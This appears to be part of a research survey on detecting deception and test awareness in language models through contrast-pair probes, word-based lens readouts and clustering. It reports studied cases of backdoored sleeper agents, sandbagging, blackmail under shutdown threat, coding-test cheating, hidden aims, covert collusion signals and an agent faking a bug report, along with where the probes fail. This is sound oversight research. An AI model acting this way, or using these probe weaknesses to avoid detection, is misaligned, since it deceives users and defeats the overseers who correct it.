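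### How a pair of prompts becomes a direction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. One system prompt reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". Researchers insert the same sentence after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it, and record the model's activations at that sentence's tokens.

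The same sentence has to follow both prompts because a model that wrote its own replies would produce true sentences after one prompt and false ones after the other. The direction could then separate true text from false text, or track some other difference in content. With identical text, any difference in activations must come from the instruction and its effect on how the model processes the sentence. Natarajan and colleagues also discard the last five tokens, so that the probe reads the activations before the sentence has become clearly true or false. The training data need not contain any lies, because the model did not choose the words and the inserted sentence may well be true.

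Researchers can compute the difference in means from these activations, which here equals the average of the differences within the pairs, deceptive minus honest. They can also take the top principal component of those differences, which treats large positive and large negative values alike. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose each activation had two numbers and four pairs gave the differences (9, 4), (−9, 5), (9, 6) and (−9, 5). The average is (0, 5), so the difference in means points along the second number, which rises after every deceptive instruction. The principal component of these raw differences points along the first number because its changes are larger, even though it falls after half of the deceptive instructions. The component also has no sign, so researchers must use the instructions to decide which end means "deceptive". Natarajan and colleagues use a third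 method, training a logistic regression to predict which instruction came before the text.

### The sleeper-agent probe

The best-known early success used even less data. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models that it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes, which it called defection, when the prompt gave 2024. The researchers took one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and answered it once with "no" and once with "yes". They then subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text. The method relies on the researchers' judgement of which answer a dangerous model would give, rather than on a rule of consistency between the paired answers.

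They then projected the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had written any code. The AUC was 0.993, although the pair mentioned neither the year nor security holes. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method also worked on other base models and on models trained to insult the user.

Some controls were reassuring. The direction separated nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. It also gave similar scores to non-coding questions from both years, so it was not just detecting the date. Other controls suggest that the question used to find the direction hardly mattered. Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

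Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between defecting and not defecting was so prominent in the middle layers that many methods would have found it. In some layers it was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The researchers suspected that it was prominent partly because of how they had planted the behaviour, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have anything similar. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) used the same method with two question pairs and achieved detection rates of 96 to 100 percent on a model trained to lie. Apollo Research fitted a probe to a single question in the same way, but it worked poorly on scenarios without a planted trigger.

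### Apollo's probes and targeted pairs

Apollo's main probe, from 2025, used honest and deceptive instructions followed by simple facts. The researchers trained it on Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on the model's own replies in more realistic settings. In one, the model trades shares on an inside tip and then conceals this. In others, it underperforms on a test or plays a character with a reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the probe's AUCs as 0.96 to 0.999. This is impressive transfer from simple facts, but GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes by reading the transcripts, even though Apollo had put more effort into the probes. Most of the deception must therefore have been visible in the text.

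Besides the false alarms on text about deception and on honest confessions, Apollo found replies whose individual token scores looked reasonable but whose average gave the wrong verdict. At least one honest reply got a high score for no reason the researchers could identify. A probe trained on role-play instead separated honest from deceptive replies but could not tell deceptive replies from ordinary ones. Another probe read the activations after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", and the answer "No". It told deceptive replies from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

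Natarajan and colleagues tested the default honest and deceptive prompts on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten data sets. The AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, to 0.374, on the part of MASK that pressures the model to lie about known facts. On sandbagging it was 0.518, close to chance. Probes trained on labelled examples from each data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the model's activations contained information that the paired prompts failed to capture.

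The researchers then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception from a published taxonomy, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and added seven control pairs for things like jokes and role-play. They also reworded the general contrast between honesty and deception in 34 ways. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of facts and 2.7 percent for the layer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0 percent.

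The best single pair, chosen with some labelled examples, raised the average AUC only to 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy pair separately for each data set gave 0.797, but this choice used the test labels. To check whether the result was luck, the researchers selected a pair on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. The selected pair ranked first again in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. They also generated new data for each kind of deception, and the matching pair beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. Targeting therefore helps somewhat if a developer knows what kind of deception to expect, although the best pair for sandbagging reached only 0.657.

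*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) suggests that transfer is so uneven because training can fail to select a direction that transfers, even when the training data contains one. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on labelled role-play replies from Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then restricted the probe to around a dozen principal components of the role-play data, chosen with labels from the test domain, and still fitted its weights on role-play alone. The score on the second insider-trading test rose to 0.929, and the sandbagging score rose to 0.832. The original probe had relied on other components, which seemed to record surface features of the role-play scenarios. When an AI judge chose the components from written descriptions, without test labels, these two scores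 were 0.881 and 0.662.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

The directions that Luikham computed from instructed and spontaneous lies overlapped only partly, but partial overlap can be enough for detection. Using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Luikham tested whether the direction from each kind of lie could detect the other kind. In the spontaneous scenarios, the system prompt gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it, without telling it to deceive, and an AI judge labelled those replies.

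| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

The last row is the relevant one for a label-free method, and 0.918 is a good result. However, it is the score of the best instructed probe, which was trained at the end of the prompt and applied to the reply. Someone without labelled lies would not have known to choose that combination. The instructed probes also failed to transfer when the task was to classify the type of deception. They correctly classified 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications, 39 percent of omissions and nearly all honest replies, which suggests that they classified most of the deceptive replies as honest. Luikham suggests that spontaneous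 deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. Another possible reason is that the judge's noisier labels kept the spontaneous probes from relying on details of one setting.

Steering mostly favoured the instructed directions. Adding the instructed direction for fabrication raised the average fabrication score on the spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. Subtracting them turned 97 and 86 percent of fabricated answers honest, far more than random directions did. (For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect.)

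This shows that the instructed direction affects deceptive behaviour, but adding it may simply have the same effect as instructing the model to lie. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, just after the model had read whether to deceive. At that position, even a probe trained on spontaneous cases barely predicted spontaneous lies, with an AUC of 0.604.

### Pairs that contrast a test with real use

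Researchers have built evaluation-awareness directions in the same way. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" They made two copies of each question, inserted the answer meaning yes in one and the answer meaning no in the other, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the answer tokens. Yes and no each appeared equally often as option A and option B, so the letter did not predict the answer's meaning.

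On Llama-3.3-70B, the direction distinguished prompts typical of testing from prompts typical of deployment with an AUC of 0.816. Prompt length scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and random directions 0.517, which rules out some simple explanations. However, the researchers used the same test questions to pick the best of 80 layers for their direction, while the random directions all came from one layer. The comparison therefore somewhat favours their direction.

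They then applied the direction to the scenarios Apollo had used for deception, on the same model. It classified 100 percent of the insider-trading prompts, 94 percent of the sandbagging prompts and 81 percent of the role-play prompts as tests. In the insider-trading and sandbagging sets, conversations with deceptive replies tended to look more test-like than those with honest replies. A deception probe that does well on these scenarios could therefore be picking up some test recognition, and the test-recognition direction could be picking up some deception.

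Hua and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that describe the situation instead of asking about it. One prompt reads "You are talking to a real user", and the other reads "You are talking to an AI evaluator". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reused the 16 pairs and reported an AUC of 0.846 at the best layer on 100 questions from the test set Nguyen and colleagues used.

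The broadest test of these pairs comes from August 2026. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied them to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. If *a*(*x*) is the activation at the last token of prompt *x*, and *x*ᵢ⁺ and *x*ᵢ⁻ are the deployment and evaluation versions of pair *i*, the direction is

*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*x*ᵢ⁻)], divided by its own length.

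A high score means that a prompt looks like real use. The researchers compared MASK questions with messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Every model had at least one layer with an AUC above 0.7, and a control with random directions indicated that this was not a general property of the activations. But the useful layer varied. In Nvidia's Nemotron, the direction worked at the last token only in the earliest layers. In the Olmo models, several layers scored below chance, ranking the prompts backwards. Without labelled prompts, a researcher would struggle to know which layers to trust.

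The direction's scores were only weakly related to signs of test awareness in the models' replies. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each reply showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies got a zero. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the direction's score and this rating stayed below 0.19. Because the researchers were reporting the largest correlation over many layers, they also calculated the largest correlation for random directions. Random directions had higher correlations in four of the six models. In the other two, the real direction's correlation was only slightly higher, for example 0.188 against 0.134 in Qwen3-32B. The models' replies therefore provide almost no confirmation that the direction tracks test awareness, though it may track awareness that the models don't verbalize.

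Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Pushing the other way did not reliably lower the rating, but ratings were already close to zero. Heidari and colleagues measured these changes against the unsteered model, so the results don't show how much a random push would have changed the ratings.

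Results are weaker when the directions are used to change a model's behavior. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering with their directions recovered less than 5 percent of the loss, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. They suspect that the model does not use this representation when it sandbags. That is plausible, since the model could follow the instruction to do badly without detecting whether it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues also found that prompts worked better than steering vectors on a model trained to write a marker tied to test recognition.

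### Obedience, role-play and wording

A model told to "be deceptive" differs in several ways from one told to "be honest". It may be preparing to lie, but it is also following a different instruction, playing a different character and processing different words. All of these differences coincide with the label in the training data.

Jayabahu worked out how closely the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree when a model answers for itself. If half the prompts carry each instruction, and the model lies at rate *d*ₕ under the honest one and *d*ₔ under the deceptive one, then

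agreement = ½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₔ].

If a model always obeys the instruction to be honest or deceptive, the agreement between the instruction and whether the model lied is 1, and no check on the training data can distinguish an instruction detector from a lie detector. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of 0.785. The cases where the model disobeyed are useful because the two detectors should classify them differently.

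The experiment was a game in which the system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In one version, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value, so the data contained no lies. Probes still identified the instruction with AUCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 on new rounds with new wordings. A high score on held-out instruction pairs therefore does not show that a probe detects lies.

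A more direct test keeps the deceptive instruction fixed and compares answers in which the model obeyed it with answers in which it told the truth anyway. A lie detector should still separate them. Only two of Jayabahu's five wordings produced at least 25 answers of each kind, and the AUCs were 0.607 and 0.080. The samples are small and the game is artificial, but a direction that tracked lying should not usually score truthful answers as more deceptive than lies, which is what an AUC of 0.080 means.

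The spontaneous scenarios best answer the objection about obedience. Luikham's spontaneous prompts did not tell the model to deceive, so obedience to such an order cannot explain the AUC of 0.918. Apollo's insider-trading result supports the same conclusion. However, a model hiding a fact writes different sentences from one disclosing it, and a probe that reads the reply could respond to those differences in these tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the differences by comparing identical denials from a lying and an honest model, but the probe that passed their test was trained on labelled falsehoods, so its success can't be credited to instruction pairs.

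Role-play remains a problem. The default probe of Natarajan and colleagues flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company. An airline executive had asked about a known software fault, and the probe may have marked the answer as deceptive because it departed from what the role called for. A probe built from prompts about overt lies classified it correctly. However, the control pairs for jokes and role-play produced scores that clustered apart from those of the deception pairs, so the deception directions were not simply role-play directions. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a control that should help with role-play. They ask the model whether it responded truthfully, insert "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and take the difference between the two scores. This cancels anything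 the fictional setting adds equally to both.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that a probe may detect the wording of the instruction rather than the intent to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect intent, because the prompts had a large effect and changing the facts had little, but a probe that detected wording would show the same pattern. Using many wordings and testing on new ones helps, though it still doesn't separate an instruction to deceive from an intention to deceive. Comparing the result with random directions can show that it is better than chance, but not whether the direction tracks deception or some other real feature.

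Probes for evaluation awareness may similarly be detecting format, because benchmark questions look different from chat messages. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate the two, and then rewrote real users' messages as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten messages as evaluations. A second probe, trained on examples of evaluations and real use in both formats, classified only 7.2 percent of them as evaluations. However, the informal "evaluation" prompts in its training data were opening lines from a dialogue data set, and the probe may have learned to recognise those lines. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as an evaluation.

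Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar weakness in models' answers. For example, Gemma 2 9B's AUC for telling evaluations from real use fell from 0.676 to 0.508 when format no longer matched context. Probes still had AUCs above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' answers below chance. Steering several layers at once also changed results on three tasks, while steering with random directions did not. These results make it less likely that all such probes detect only surface form.

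Hua and colleagues' pairs avoid the format problem in training, since both versions share a style and a topic. The problem returns in testing because MASK questions and WildChat messages differ in subject, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, so a direction that partly tracked style could still score well. The pairs also state who the model is talking to, so a model that reads "AI evaluator" has been told about the test, whereas the model that testers worry about has to infer it.

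Devbunova's remedy of breaking the link between a label and the features that accompany it in the training data also works for deception, at least in Jayabahu's game. Gemma 2 9B was rewarded for lying to rivals and did so every time. A probe for the secret value, trained only on talks with allies, scored 0.006 on talks with rivals, because with allies the true answer and the required answer are always the same. Training on both kinds of talk raised the score to 1.000, although it also doubled the number of examples. Devbunova could mix formats and contexts without checking what the model had detected, because the origin of each prompt was known. Mixing honest and deceptive cases requires examples in which the model lied and the truth is known. The game's system prompt supplies the truth, but a developer who has not yet caught a model lying may have no such examples.

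## Can the model's own vocabulary supply the directions?

To produce text, a language model has to connect its internal vectors with words, and it learns these connections from ordinary text. A word seed is a direction taken from one of these connections. The researcher chooses a word, such as "fake", and looks up its direction. This doesn't require telling the model to lie or having a record of it lying. The method assumes that when a model recognises a staged test or is about to conceal something, it represents this in a form close to the words for it.

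### Looking up a word's direction

For every token, a model stores an input embedding, which enters the residual stream when the token occurs in the text, and a row in the unembedding matrix. Either vector can serve as a direction, but the input embedding of "fake" mainly matches activations where the model is reading that word, and the unembedding row mainly matches activations where the model is about to write it. An investigator wants a sign in the middle layers that the model represents a situation as fake when it is neither reading nor writing the word.

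Researchers often apply the unembedding matrix to the middle layers anyway, a method called the logit lens. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, so that the pattern for "fake" is the same halfway through the model as at the end. This assumption is reasonable in the last layers, where little remains to change the activation, but gets worse in earlier layers. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, and its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "fake" and (0, 1) for "table". A middle-layer activation of (0.1, 1.5) would score 0.1 for "fake" and 1.5 for "table". But if the later layers double the second number and move it into first place, this activation pushes the model towards "fake", even though the logit lens scores "table" higher.

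### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do. If one number in a middle-layer activation changes slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, both at that token and at every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final activation moves for each number in the middle one. The researchers average it:

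*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*),

where *h*(*t*) is the activation at the chosen layer and token position *t*, and *f*(*t*′) is the final activation at position *t*′, which is *t* or any later position. The average runs over all such positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Multiplying a token's unembedding row *w* by this matrix gives the token's direction at that layer, *v* = *wJ*.

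In the toy model, *J* has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by the activation (0.1, 1.5) gives (3.0, 0.1), so "fake" now scores 3.0 and "table" scores 0.1. The same result follows from the direction for "fake", which is (1, 0) times *J*, or (0, 2):

*v* · *h* = (0 × 0.1) + (2 × 1.5) = 3.0.

Dividing *v* by its length gives the unit direction (0, 1). In a real model, the lens also applies the model's normalisation step before the unembedding matrix. Researchers then usually look at the ten or twenty highest-ranked tokens.

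The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose the first number in the activation raises the score for "fake" by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in another, while the second number raises it by 2 in both. The average keeps only the second effect. The resulting direction, calculated without any reference to deception, tends to make the model say the word at some point in many contexts, whether or not it does so in this one.

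Derivatives describe small changes and averages describe typical passages, so the researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers in particular cases. They used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle-layer readout, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" part of the activation with an "ant" part, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

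The Jacobian lens found unspoken concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts the team tried, though the margin was modest on two. The team still considers the logit lens very useful in practice. A third method, the tuned lens, did worst. It uses a map trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the steps towards it.

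The Jacobian lens covers only part of a model. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they turn into predictions of the next token in the last few. Even in the layers between, the words it picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### Removing the words for a staged test

The paper's main evidence on evaluation awareness comes from a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. Emails in the inbox show that an executive is having an affair and will shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout contained "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

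To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected the tokens that reached the top 20 at any layer and position in six versions of the scenario, and kept the 28 that unambiguously marked the scenario as artificial. These included "fake", "scenario", "benchmark", "mock" and "testing", and fragments such as "hypoth" and "evalu". The researchers then removed the 28 tokens' directions from the middle layers at every position and ran each version 30 times.

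The model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71 percent of runs without the ablation and 3 percent with it. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would occur in the ablated runs only about once in 10,000 times.

In the first of these results, some of the fall from 71 to 3 percent may reflect a loss of the words rather than the recognition. Removing a direction that makes a model more likely to say "fake" will make it less likely to say "fake". In another of the paper's experiments, removing a concept's direction from the later middle layers made the model less likely to name the concept even when asked to.

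The rise in blackmail is better evidence, because nothing on the list relates to blackmail. But the researchers compared the ablated model only with the intact one. Removing 28 unrelated words of similar strength would show how much of the rise comes from the disturbance alone.

In 93 percent of the ablated runs, the model still did not attempt blackmail, and it usually reasoned that blackmail would be wrong. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the model's good behaviour before the ablation may have depended partly on knowing it was being tested. The word "partly" seems right. The experiment covers only one scenario and one model.

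In an appendix, the researchers try to turn the same idea into a measurement. The score is the average log-probability that the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". They computed it at the start of the assistant's turns in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. They compared it with Natural Language Autoencoders, whose descriptions had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. On those 198 positions and a sample of 594 others, the score predicted the flags with an AUC of 0.853. Neither method is ground truth, and because both read the same activations, they could make the same mistakes.

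Other checks in the appendix don't depend on the flags. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets of prompts, and the change was statistically significant on eight. Comparisons with real use were less clear, with 12 of 16 evaluations scoring above ordinary coding sessions and 10 above ordinary chat conversations. The model may not have recognised the six that didn't score above chat as tests, or it may have recognised them in a way that the two-word score missed. The researchers present the score as a proof of concept and expect a longer word list to do better.

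### Two models with planted aims

The researchers also tried the lens on two model organisms. Other researchers had trained the first in three stages. They trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on such tasks, during which it learned to cheat often and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training then made it behave well in chat, though not as well in coding. The lens team compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had been through none of them.

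The researchers used 40 ordinary coding requests. In one, a user asks for a function that checks credit card numbers, and there is no test to cheat on. They made the reply begin with "I" and counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" or a variant appeared in the top ten tokens. These words appeared often at all three stages of the cheating model and essentially never in the baseline. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no difference.

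The baseline makes this a fair comparison, and the requests contained no hint of deceit. However, the words already appeared after the first stage, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but reinforcement learning had not yet rewarded it for cheating. They may reflect an early disposition to cheat, or an association between coding and fraud that the model picked up from the documents. A model could have that association without any plan to act on it.

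The second model has a planted aim of catering to the supposed fixed biases of the systems that graded it during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It hides this aim from users. The researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens at the start of its replies. Both words appeared when the model was given a request for a banana bread recipe, a question about itself, and the problem 17 times 23. Neither appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the planted aim. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the aim.

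The researchers knew the hidden aim when they chose "reward" and "bias". An auditor who didn't know it would have seen those two words in a list that was mostly words like "assistant", "bot" and "prompt". Comparing the list with the baseline's would make the two words stand out, but an auditor of a real model usually has no version of it known to be free of hidden aims.

### What a word in the readout can mean

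A detector that counts the word "fake" would treat three different cases in the audits alike. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" seems to mean that the test is staged. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results that an auditor had planted, the readout filled with "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which described someone else's deception. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery, "fake" appeared at the word "add" and described the model's own deception.

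The paper describes this weakness as reading a "bag of concepts", because the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. It can't distinguish "I am deceiving the user" from "the user is deceiving me". Role-play causes a similar problem. When Sonnet 4.5 played other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, and "fictional" is one of the two words in the evaluation-awareness score.

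In an experiment where the model copied out an unrelated sentence, just naming a concept in the prompt made it appear in the readout on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. In one audit, researchers traced the word "hiding" in the readout to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. The word appeared as the model called a tool whose wrong result it later silently replaced, but before that result had arrived.

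Choosing words after looking at the readouts also risks picking words that appeared by chance. The top 20 tokens at ten layers and 1,000 positions make 200,000 entries, which will include some alarming words. Choosing words this way is legitimate for an ablation, because the model's behaviour afterwards provides a separate test. For detection, the list must be tested on transcripts that weren't used to choose it. A long list is also weaker evidence than it appears, because "fake", "fictional" and "sham" in one readout are closer to one observation than to three. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that many of the roughly 25 words active at one time may be facets of a single idea.

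Many useful concepts have no token of their own. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", which the reader must recognise as the start of a longer word. The researchers' partial remedy, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages, subtract the average for all the other words, and adjust for how the activations normally vary. This lens shows "blackmail" as a whole word, but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer too early. Methods that write out whole phrases avoid the fixed vocabulary but require training additional models.

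The most serious limit is that the lens cannot read processing that never takes a form the model could put into words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks used the language of the passage, but only the first two depended on the part of the processing that the lens can read. In a similar experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the readout, although numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the line was.

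Deception could work in the same way. The researchers accept that a misaligned behaviour might run as automatically as Spanish grammar does if training has reinforced it often enough. So they recommend the lens as a way to pick out transcripts for review with little effort, and do not claim that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. A readout without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially for the behaviours that training has reinforced most.

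### Tests on open models

Anthropic released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, as reported in the commentary that Dehaene and colleagues also contributed to.

An attempt on two small, old models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, gave a less favourable result. It measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself would write next. The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. This is weak evidence about the Jacobian lens's intended use, because the original paper also found it to be the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token. A second measure, predicting tokens up to five places ahead, is closer to that use, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. However, both measures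 test what a model will say rather than what it could say, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The attempt didn't test whether the Jacobian lens can find an unspoken concept in models this small.

The replication's author also described two mistakes that apply to any word-based readout. Rankings reward common tokens, so a lens can score well by always predicting commas. A pared-down Jacobian lens also appeared to succeed, winning at 7 of the 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it had produced only nine different top tokens, all filler. Comparing each word with control words, as the evaluation-awareness score does, and reading the tokens would guard against both mistakes.

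Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the lens for a task closer to lie detection. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true, then tested whether the model believed the statements or was only acting as if it did. They counted the words indicating falsity among the lens's top ten tokens. Their list has 15 English words, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese words taken from the model's reasoning, because Qwen's readouts mix the two languages.

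Just after a false statement in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 falsity words in the top ten, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after false statements and 0.010 after true ones. Models trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for other false facts. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same pattern of results, so training had not simply moved the representation to where the old lens couldn't detect it.

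This is good evidence that falsity words appear when a model registers a statement as false, but weaker evidence that their absence means the model believes the statement. Sutradhar and Roger also challenged the trained model twice about each fact, and it held on to the fact in only 47 percent of conversations. The count of falsity words was no better than guessing at separating the facts the model never held on to from the rest (AUC 0.47), though it should have been higher for those facts if it measured hidden doubt. After further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, the AUC was 0.79.

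The trained models averaged at least 0.31 falsity words for a set of plainly false statements when these were in the ordinary system prompt, but almost none when they were inside the tag. Training may have led the models to treat anything inside the tag as true, or to disregard whether it is true. These experiments don't test lying directly. The original model would not assert the false facts, so to compare the models during answers, the researchers had it read answers that the trained model had written.

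The largest open model in these tests is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) ran copies of it in groups of four agents, two of which had private instructions to work together against the group's task. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the readouts of 86 of 100 colluding agents just before they replied, and in those of 33 of 100 copies in the same position with honest instructions. Words for remorse separated colluding from honest copies far better, appearing in 51 colluders and 3 honest copies. At least 29 of the 33 honest copies must have been counted only because of misrepresentation words, which most people would put on a list first.

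The colluders had been told to collude, so these words may echo the instruction, as in any comparison of instruction pairs. An intervention in a card game gives firmer evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour. One agent signalled through casual remarks whether the count of the cards was "hot", neutral or negative, and its partner decoded the signal. When the researchers swapped the directions for "HOT" and "Negative" in the partner's activations, it read 57 percent of negative hands as hot, compared with 2 percent normally. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect. This confirms on an open model that lens directions can carry unspoken content, although the content was a message and not an intention to deceive.

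Molinari and Bettineschi compared two ways to detect collusion: a fixed list of collusion words and their own method, J-PACT, which needs no list. J-PACT looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. In a simplified version with four agents, a word in both agents' readouts adds 1 to the pair's score if no other agent has it, 0.5 if a third agent also has it, and 0 if all four do. The pair with the highest average is the suspect. The table gives AUCs averaged over four open models.

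| Detector | Main scenarios | Agents with different roles | Hidden card signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word list | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Probe trained on labelled collusion | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

The word list's scores varied widely around their average. On the main scenarios it scored 0.984 with Llama-3.3-70B but 0.395, worse than guessing, with GPT-OSS-20B. Without labelled cases, a user of the list could not tell whether it would work on their model. J-PACT was steadier on these scenarios, scoring at least 0.838 on every model, but it assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. When the agents had different jobs, such as one developer and three reviewers, honest agents also shared words that the others lacked, and J-PACT did little better than chance.

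## Can clustering find deception as a natural group?

A word seed works only if someone picks the right word. Clustering doesn't require the researcher to choose one. The researcher runs a model on many inputs, collects the activations without labelling them, and applies an algorithm that groups nearby activations together. If deceptive activations lie far from honest ones, the algorithm may separate them.

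### Principal components and k-means

Some methods for contrast pairs apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences within pairs, but PCA also works on unmarked activations. It subtracts the average activation, then finds the first principal component, which is the direction along which the scores have the largest variance (the average squared distance from their mean). The second component is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. For example, the four activations (6, 1), (6, −1), (−6, 1) and (−6, −1) have a variance of 36 along the first number and 1 along the second, so the first component is (1, 0). If the second number recorded whether the model was lying, scores along the first component would give no information about it.

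The k-means algorithm produces groups instead of directions, and the researcher chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. This makes the squared distances between activations and their centres small. With *k* = 2, the best division of the four activations has centres at (6, 0) and (−6, 0), so this division also ignores the second number.

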